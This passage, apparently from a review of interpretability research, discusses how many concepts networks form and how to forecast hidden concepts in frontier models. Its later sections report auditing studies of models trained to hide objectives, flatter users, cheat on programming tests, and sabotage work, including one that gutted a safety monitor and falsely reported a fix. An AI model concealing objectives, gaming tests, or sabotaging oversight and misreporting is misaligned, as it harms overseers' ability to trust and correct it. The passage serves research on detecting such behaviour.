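| Average precision above 30% | 34 of 105 |
| A person recognises the part in a unit's top 10 images | 59 of 105 |
| A combination of units finds over half of all examples, regardless of false alarms | 71 of 105 |

The middle row shows how much better a network can look when it is judged by a few strong responses. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues think this may be why earlier researchers, who had looked at a handful of pictures, believed that units responding to parts were common. The bottom row shows that units respond to most parts fairly often, but also to many other things.

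The parts that units did detect were mostly large, like a horse's torso, or useful for recognising the object, like a bicycle's wheel. Units mostly did not detect eyes, tails or headlights. To measure usefulness, the researchers blacked out each part and recorded how far the network's score for the object fell. How well units detected a part correlated at 0.65 with its usefulness and 0.7 with its size. Large parts also tended to be useful, and small parts are harder to locate accurately, so it is hard to tell whether size or usefulness matters. Bicycle wheels and people's heads suggest that usefulness matters, since they are fairly small but units detected them well.

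Parts were harder still to find in a version of AlexNet trained to name scenes, where the mean average precision was 18.1%. That network still forms many unnamed categories, since many of its units respond to whole objects. Detecting a horse's leg is probably less useful for naming scenes than for telling a horse from a cow.

### What researchers choose to publish

Researchers are more likely to write about a unit that responds to Spider-Man than one that responds to nothing recognisable, so published examples can make clear categories look more common than they are. The size of modern dictionaries makes this a serious problem. The largest one for Claude 3 Sonnet had 11.7 million entries that were ever active. If only one in a thousand corresponded to a clear category, researchers would still have 11,700 good examples to choose from.

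The search for object parts gives a rough estimate of the effect. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues found that about nine of the 256 units were especially important for recognising any one kind of object. Of these, 40% responded to a part of that object, compared with 7% of all units. A researcher who started with the most important units, as would be natural, would see parts nearly six times as often as one who picked units at random.

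Random samples of units, like those used for CLIP and Gemma, avoid this bias within one network. But researchers also choose the networks, layers and settings. Simon and Zou, for example, trained 20 SAEs for each layer and kept the one whose best entries matched Swiss-Prot most closely. This makes sense for a tool for biologists, but it makes 143 concepts a best case. The shuffled model also had several attempts for each layer and still matched no concepts, so the choice of SAE can't explain the whole result.

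Nobody knows how many teams looked for a category, failed to find it and published nothing. Counting these failures would lower the estimated rate most for the kinds of category that people find exciting, because people are most likely to look for those.

### Whether features can be counted

Counting also assumes that a network has a definite number of features, which the results of Zhang and colleagues make doubtful. They took the entry for a given letter in an SAE dictionary of about 4,000 entries and looked for matching entries in a dictionary 16 times as large. With 40 entries active per token, a typical letter's entry split into 579 narrower ones, which together covered three quarters of the original. With 160 active per token, it split into 1,922. The language model was the same each time, so the number of narrower entries depends on the SAE.

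The overlap between entries also changed. Some entries represent all the words that begin with a letter, such as "s", and others only some of those words, such as those that begin with "st". In the large dictionary with 40 active entries, the broad entry was active in only 41% of the cases where a narrow one was. This rose to 91% with 160 active entries and 99% with 640. A researcher would therefore see two mostly separate categories with 40 active entries, but one category inside the other with 640.

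Some of what a network represents may not divide into separate categories. In the theory of Saxe and colleagues, the months of the year form a ring, which one could divide into four seasons, twelve months or any other number of arcs. Human words also don't always match a network's categories. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues found a unit that responds to wheels on cars, legs on cows and paws on cats. It looks like a mixture of three categories, or a failure to form any of them, unless the network has a single category like "the part that touches the ground".

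This objection is strongest against statements such as "the model has ten million features" and weaker against counts that start from a list of concepts. Researchers can determine whether any entry in the SAE's dictionary finds zinc-binding sites with an F1 above 0.5, however many pieces the SAE has split the category into. The answer may change with another dictionary, but it does not require the network to have a fixed number of features.

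### The strongest claim the counts allow

Researchers who search a trained network for a fixed list of categories that its training signal did not name can expect to find some but not most of them, if false alarms count against a match. The share found was 5% for visual concepts in a scene network and about a third for both object parts and protein concepts. These figures can't be averaged into a general rate because the lists and criteria differ too much. The protein result has the best support because it comes from an outside database, held up on new proteins, and disappeared when Simon and Zou shuffled the weights.

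The counts are better evidence of which categories form than of how many do. Networks trained on scene labels formed more object units than networks trained on self-supervised tasks, and a network trained on objects represented object parts better than one trained on scenes. In each case, the category was more likely to form where it helped with the task. Gemma-2-2B, the language model in these counts, has only about two billion weights, so none of the rates applies directly to a frontier model.

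## Predicting which hidden concepts a frontier model holds

Researchers found the categories in scene classifiers, game players and language models by searching the networks after training. A search of a frontier model can cover millions of dictionary entries and still miss the concept that matters, so it would help to know in advance which concepts to expect.

### Explanations and forecasts

A category is easy to explain once someone has found it, but the explanation gives little guidance about which categories the next network will form. Radford and colleagues found a sentiment unit, which helps a network predict the rest of a review. Units for the reviewer's age or for whether the product had broken would also help, so the same explanation would have fitted either of those.

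A forecaster has to name the category, the model and the test before anyone runs the test, so that the forecast can turn out wrong. Hinton's untested prediction that "spouse" would make his network encode people's sex was one such forecast.

The earlier cases suggest a rule for making such forecasts. A network will probably form a category if:

- it can infer the category from its input;
- the category lowers the loss by more than cheaper cues already do;
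- the category comes up often enough during training.

The first condition holds for the Othello board because the moves determine the colour of every disc. The second fits the scene classifier, where the number of units for an object correlated at 0.84 with the object's usefulness. It also fits Hinton's network, which did not encode a person's sex because the relationship word already gave the sex of the answer. The third fits the finding by Saxe and colleagues that a network does not learn a category whose coherence is below a threshold.

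These cases do not test the rule, because the rule is based on them. The rule also cannot show that a category is absent, because the networks that Ravichander and colleagues studied encoded tense without needing it.

### A common concept and a rare one

The average saving per document combines how often a concept comes up with how much it helps. The following numbers are invented.

| | Common concept | Rare concept |
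|---|---|---|
| Share of documents that contain it | 1 in 2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Bits saved in each of those documents | 2 | 50 |
| Average saving over all documents | 1 bit | 0.005 bits |

Saving 50 bits on a single document means the model gives the text a probability about a million billion times higher than before. But the rare concept lowers the average loss only 1/200 as much as the common one. Training reduces the average loss, so the rare concept will probably form later than the common one, if it forms at all.

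Simpler cues can make the difference larger. Suppose the rare concept is "someone in this text is deceiving an auditor", and words such as "fraud" and "invoice" already provide 45 of the 50 bits. The concept then saves only 5 more bits in each document where it applies, or 0.0005 bits averaged over all documents.

A large model may still learn a concept that appears in only one of every 10,000 documents. A training set of a billion documents would contain 100,000 examples, and a model with more capacity can represent weaker patterns. The rule is therefore better for ranking concepts by how likely they are to form than for predicting whether any one of them will form.

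How much a concept reduces the loss has little to do with how much it matters for safety. For example, recognising that nobody will check a piece of work might help a model predict only a little web text, but a model that recognised this could behave differently whenever it was unsupervised. If such a concept forms late, researchers who study a small model or an early stage of training may wrongly conclude that larger models lack it too.

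The frequencies also change between stages of training. Tests of AI systems are rare in web text but may be common in later training, so a forecast based only on the pretraining text would underestimate how likely evaluation awareness is.

### Frequency and the concepts a dictionary finds

Templeton and colleagues tested how a concept's frequency affects whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has an entry for it. They gave Claude 3 Sonnet a short prompt such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five entries most active on the last token. Sonnet described what each entry responds to, and a person judged whether the description singled out the concept. The description "mid-20th century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" barely qualified, while "mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" did not.

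Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the largest dictionary had entries for only about 60% of the boroughs. The missing entries therefore reflect a limit of the dictionary, not of the model.

The researchers then tested between 100 and 200 concepts in each of four groups: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They chose concepts with unambiguous one-word names and counted how often each name appeared in text similar to the SAE's training data. Common concepts almost always had an entry, and rare ones usually did not. The frequency at which a concept had a 50% chance of having an entry was similar in all four groups.

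In all three dictionaries, that frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live entries, even though the largest dictionary had more than ten times as many live entries as the smallest. By this estimate, a concept that comes up once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with roughly a billion live entries.

We can apply this to the rare concept in the invented example. If documents average 1,000 tokens, and the concept comes up once in each document that contains it, it comes up once in ten million tokens. The largest dictionary, with 11.7 million live entries, would have a slightly better than even chance of including it. The next largest, with 2.7 million, would probably not include it.

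This result supports the third condition only indirectly. The SAEs learned from text much like Sonnet's own training text, so Templeton and colleagues could not tell whether a concept's frequency mattered to the model or only to the SAE. The borough results suggest that the SAE needs more examples than the model does. Templeton and colleagues also tested concepts that the training signal names. A category such as "deceiving an auditor" has no single word to count, so even its frequency is hard to estimate.

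A concept without its own dictionary entry can still be identified by several entries together. Templeton and colleagues give the example of "large non-capital city" and "in New York state", which together pick out New York City. A researcher who suspects that a model has a rare concept can also collect examples and train a probe, without using a dictionary. Researchers are therefore most likely to miss concepts that are both rare and unsuspected.

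### Do separately trained models agree?

If separately trained models form the same categories, researchers can use the categories they find in one model to predict those in another. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, tested whether single neurons match across five copies of the same small language model, trained on the same data from different random starting weights. These copies differ about as little as two models can, so they should agree more than models from different companies do.

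Researchers took each unit in one model and found the unit in each other model whose activations correlated with it most strongly over 100 million tokens. Because some of the tens of thousands of units will match quite well by luck, they also found the best match among random mixtures of the other model's units, as a baseline. They called a unit universal if its average correlation with its best matches exceeded the baseline by more than 0.5.

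Only 1,253 of the 98,304 units in the medium-sized model, or about 1.3%, passed the threshold of 0.5. The share was similar in a Pythia model and about 4% in the smallest GPT-2. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold is arbitrary, so a different one would change these percentages.

The universal units were mostly easy to interpret. They were usually inactive and occasionally very active, as expected of units for specific features. One responds to medical text, such as abstracts of medical papers. No target in next-token prediction marks a passage as medical, yet all five models formed this category. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), a later study of five GPT-2 models, found that universal units appear early in training, that over 80% of them remain universal at later stages, and that removing them makes the models' predictions significantly worse.

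Even at a rate of 1% to 5%, the models could share more than a few of their categories. Like the linear networks of Saxe and colleagues, they could represent the same category along different directions. Comparing units would miss such a category, but comparing similarities between inputs would detect it.

Huh and colleagues made a much broader claim about such similarities in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024). According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), they proposed that more capable models converge on a shared statistical representation of the world, even when they differ in design, training data and type of input. The evidence was that similarity scores between models rise as they become more capable.

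In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues (2026) found two reasons why these similarity scores can rise without the models converging. Layers with more units can get higher scores by chance. Larger models also have more layers, and researchers often report the best match among all pairs of layers. Two 12-layer models have 144 such pairs, while two 48-layer models have 2,304, so the best score will tend to be higher for the larger models even if the layers have nothing in common.

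To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues calculated how high the scores would be if the inputs to the two models did not correspond. After the correction, the upward trend largely disappeared for measures that compare the overall arrangement of inputs, but it remained for measures of whether each input has the same nearest neighbours in both models. So two capable models will often both place a dolphin close to a whale, but they may differ in how much further away they place a bicycle.

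This is useful for forecasting, but it does not show that both models have a category such as "marine mammal", because nearest neighbours can match even if neither model draws a boundary around the group. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that similarity alone is not enough to determine what a model represents. If a state occurs for dogs and also for foxes seen at night, it might represent "dog", with the foxes as mistakes, or "dog or fox at night", with no mistakes. The paper recommends looking at the task the representation serves. For the cases here, that means intervening on the representation and testing what changes.

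### Natural abstractions

John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis gives a reason to expect models to share concepts with each other and with people. It starts from the observation that most details of a physical system have no effect on things far from it. A gas has a huge number of molecules, but predicting how it pushes on a piston takes little more than its pressure, volume and temperature. According to Wentworth, most systems have short summaries like this, many different kinds of learner will find the same ones, and people's everyday concepts are mostly such summaries.

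If he is right, we could predict many of a model's concepts by listing our own. The medical unit and the whale's neighbours fit this view, but they also fit a simpler explanation. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they could pick up human categories from it even if nothing in the physical world favoured those categories.

A more serious objection is that different tasks make different summaries useful. Lamps and dogs both exist in the world, but the scene network had several units for lamps and the object network had many for dogs. People and language models also have different tasks, which limits how far their concepts have to agree.

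A learner that needs the same information as people may still divide it differently, as Othello-GPT did with "mine" and "theirs". This result could count as a success for Wentworth's hypothesis, because the network found the state of the board, or as a failure, because it did not use black and white. It is hard to tell what would refute the hypothesis unless it specifies how close a match has to be. It is also less clear how the hypothesis applies to categories such as flattery or deception, which depend on people's intentions and have no obvious equivalent of pressure and temperature.

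### Blind searches for a planted objective

In a blind test, investigators look for a concept without knowing what it is, and someone who does know can count what they miss. Marks and colleagues ran such a test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to exploit errors in reward models, the networks that score answers during reinforcement learning, and then to conceal this objective. The model's odd habits all served the single aim of getting high scores.

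*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts how four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three of them found it. The successful teams could examine the model's activations and training data, while the fourth could only prompt it. Helpful methods included SAEs, attempts to provoke revealing answers, and searches of the training data. Four teams are too few to measure how much each method contributed, and each person can take part only once, because afterwards they know the objective.

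AI agents can play this game repeatedly. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an agent with similar tools found the same objective in 13% of attempts. It often fixed on an early idea without considering others. Combining the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and searches of the training data helped most. The developers had used this game to improve their agents, so these rates may overstate how well the agents would do on a new model.

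Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test with 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing the regulation of AI. They planted each behaviour by training on either example conversations or documents that describe the behaviour, and then used two methods to train the models not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and made ten guesses. It succeeded if any of them was right.

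| What the agent had in addition to ordinary chat | Success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |
| A second model that writes openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| A second model that helps generate likely user messages | 53.2% |
| A second model that writes texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |

The three best tools use only text, not the model's activations. Tools that use activations helped on some models that had learned their behaviour from documents, but reduced success on models trained more strongly not to confess. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) helped little overall. In their best example, they raised detection of opposition to AI regulation from 1 in 16 attempts to 8 in 16 by pointing to features for AI governance and criticism of government. Writing openings for the same model's answers led to detection in 15 of 16 attempts.

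Agents could also fail after finding a relevant feature. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. SAEs revealed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and did not work out what the model was doing.

Some failures may occur because the model lacks the planted behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 of the AuditBench models against criteria fixed in advance. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour in more than half of the situations meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. Only seven passed. The models tested appear to be the smaller versions based on Qwen, not the Llama models in the table, which Sheshadri and colleagues had checked with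 their own test.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (*Introspection Adapters*, 2026) tried to get models to report their own planted behaviours. They trained a small set of extra weights on hundreds of models with known behaviours, so that adding these weights to a new model makes it describe what it has learned. On AuditBench, this tool succeeded 59% of the time. Shenoy and colleagues give 53% for the next-best tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58% for theirs, so the lead may be very small.

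The results on a copy of the model built by Marks and colleagues are more relevant to hidden concepts. The copy reported 16 of its 52 planted habits with the additional weights and two without them, but it never reported the objective behind all 52. An auditor could learn of many separate habits in this way and still miss the category that connects them.

Anthropic has also tested the audit it runs before releasing a model. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), researchers trained three models to sabotage the company's work, but did not train them to hide it. When asked to fix a safety monitor that kept running out of memory, one of them removed the patterns the monitor was supposed to look for and reported that it had fixed the problem. A human auditor, working with an automated agent, had two hours to tell these three models from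 two harmless ones and got all five right. Guessing separately for each model would do that once in 32 attempts.

Working alone, the agent identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had flagged incriminating conversations with the other two, but these barely changed the averages over about 2,100 conversations per model, and its summaries left them out. The person found these conversations by reading the ones with the highest scores. A rare but serious behaviour can have little effect on an average for the same reason that a rare concept contributes little to the average loss.

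### Planted and unplanted concepts

Planting an objective in a model gives researchers a known answer, but it may make the answer unusually easy to find. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared the activations of 33 such models with those of the same models before finetuning. Even on unrelated text, the differences revealed what the finetuning had been about. Ordinary training covers many subjects at once and would leave much weaker traces.

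The way researchers plant a behaviour also greatly affects how well they can identify it from activations. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, gave small models harmless habits, such as a preference for Italian food, in seven ways. They adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often, then tried to identify the habit with four tools that use activations. The tools' success varied widely between models that behaved alike.

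Habits were often harder to find when the researchers mixed them into the model's normal later training, which is closer to how unwanted habits would arise in practice. They were usually much harder to find when a model learned them by imitating another model's answers. Szablewski and colleagues also tried SAEs but left them out of the main results because they provided too little useful information.

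The additional training can damage a model in other ways. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes two models that each showed a planted behaviour in 71% of cases. One of them answered ordinary questions normally, while the other repeated itself. A tool could score well on the second model just by detecting the damage.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) looked for odd behaviour in ordinary models instead of planting it. Gemma-3-27B misread a short function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the two inputs "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only one of 30. The edit showed that the names had misled the model, which provides a known answer about the cause of the error without any special training.

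Karvonen and colleagues collected many such edits and asked another model, Claude Opus 4.8, to predict which ones would change the behaviour. Its predictions were no better with SAEs, or with either of two other tools that describe activations in words, than with the conversation alone. All three tools had helped in earlier tests with planted behaviours.

The researchers suggest that a planted habit stands out because it activates concepts unrelated to the prompt. An unplanted behaviour usually depends on something in the prompt, such as the names "max" and "min". The tools' outputs generally included both the cause and the behaviour but rarely connected them. For one tool, the output included the connection in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit mattered.

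This test shows that even a correct list of a model's active concepts may not help anyone predict what the model will do. The test is not evidence against steering or ablation, because it allowed the tools to read activations but not to change them. That restriction was there because changing activations would come close to running the experiment that the predictor was supposed to forecast.

Planted objectives are best for testing whether a particular search would find a particular kind of target. They are little help in estimating how many unplanted concepts a model has or in identifying them. The people who planted the objectives could also name them all, so success on these tests does not show that the same methods would find a concept nobody can name.

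### Concepts without a human word

The forecasting rule implies that models should have some concepts we have no word for, because learning a pattern that helps with prediction lowers the loss whether or not people have noticed the pattern. But nobody can forecast such a concept by name, estimate its frequency or collect examples of it for a probe. AlphaZero's chess concepts are the closest we have to a tested example.

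*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that humans and machines have different concepts, and that we should invent new words to teach models precise human concepts and to give people names for the models' concepts. A useful new word has to apply in many situations but still convey something precise.

Researchers have tested a new word that controls the length of a model's answers and another that makes its answers more varied. People already had both concepts, so the experiments show that a new word can help people instruct a model, but not yet that people can learn an unfamiliar concept from one.

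A description in ordinary language is easier to understand than a new word, but it may replace the model's category with the nearest human one, as "toxic persona" may have done in GPT-4o. A new word avoids this only if people can learn to use it correctly. Researchers could test that by teaching the word with examples and then asking people to predict which new inputs activate the direction it stands for. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves did something similar, but without naming what they learned.

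If people cannot learn the concept, a name would still let researchers refer to the direction, monitor it and test what happens when they change it. They would know where the concept occurs and what it affects, but not what it means.

### Which forecasts have good support

The best-supported forecast is that a frontier model will represent common properties that are useful to infer from its text, such as sentiment, a speaker's emotions and whether a passage is medical. Several of these have turned up in separately trained models, and frontier models have more capacity than the small models in which researchers first found them. A frontier model should also place many of the same things close together as other capable models do.

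Forecasts about particular rare concepts have much less support. Frequency predicts well whether a dictionary will have an entry for an element or an animal, but no comparable study covers concepts such as "nobody will check this". To test the rule properly, researchers would need to list concepts in advance, estimate how often each comes up and how many bits it saves, and train probes for all of them with suitable controls. The list should include concepts that the rule predicts the model will lack, since otherwise a model that represented everything would appear to confirm the rule.

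The location of a concept within a model is mostly unpredictable. Only a few percent of units recur between models that differ only in their random starting weights, and details such as dropout affect whether a category has its own unit. Researchers will probably have to find a concept's direction again in each new model.

Forecasting whether a concept drives behaviour is harder still. The rule predicts which concepts help a model predict text, but a model may use a concept for that without acting on it in any way that matters for safety. For example, a model can represent lying without lying to its users. To find out whether a model acts on a concept, researchers have to intervene on that concept inside the model.
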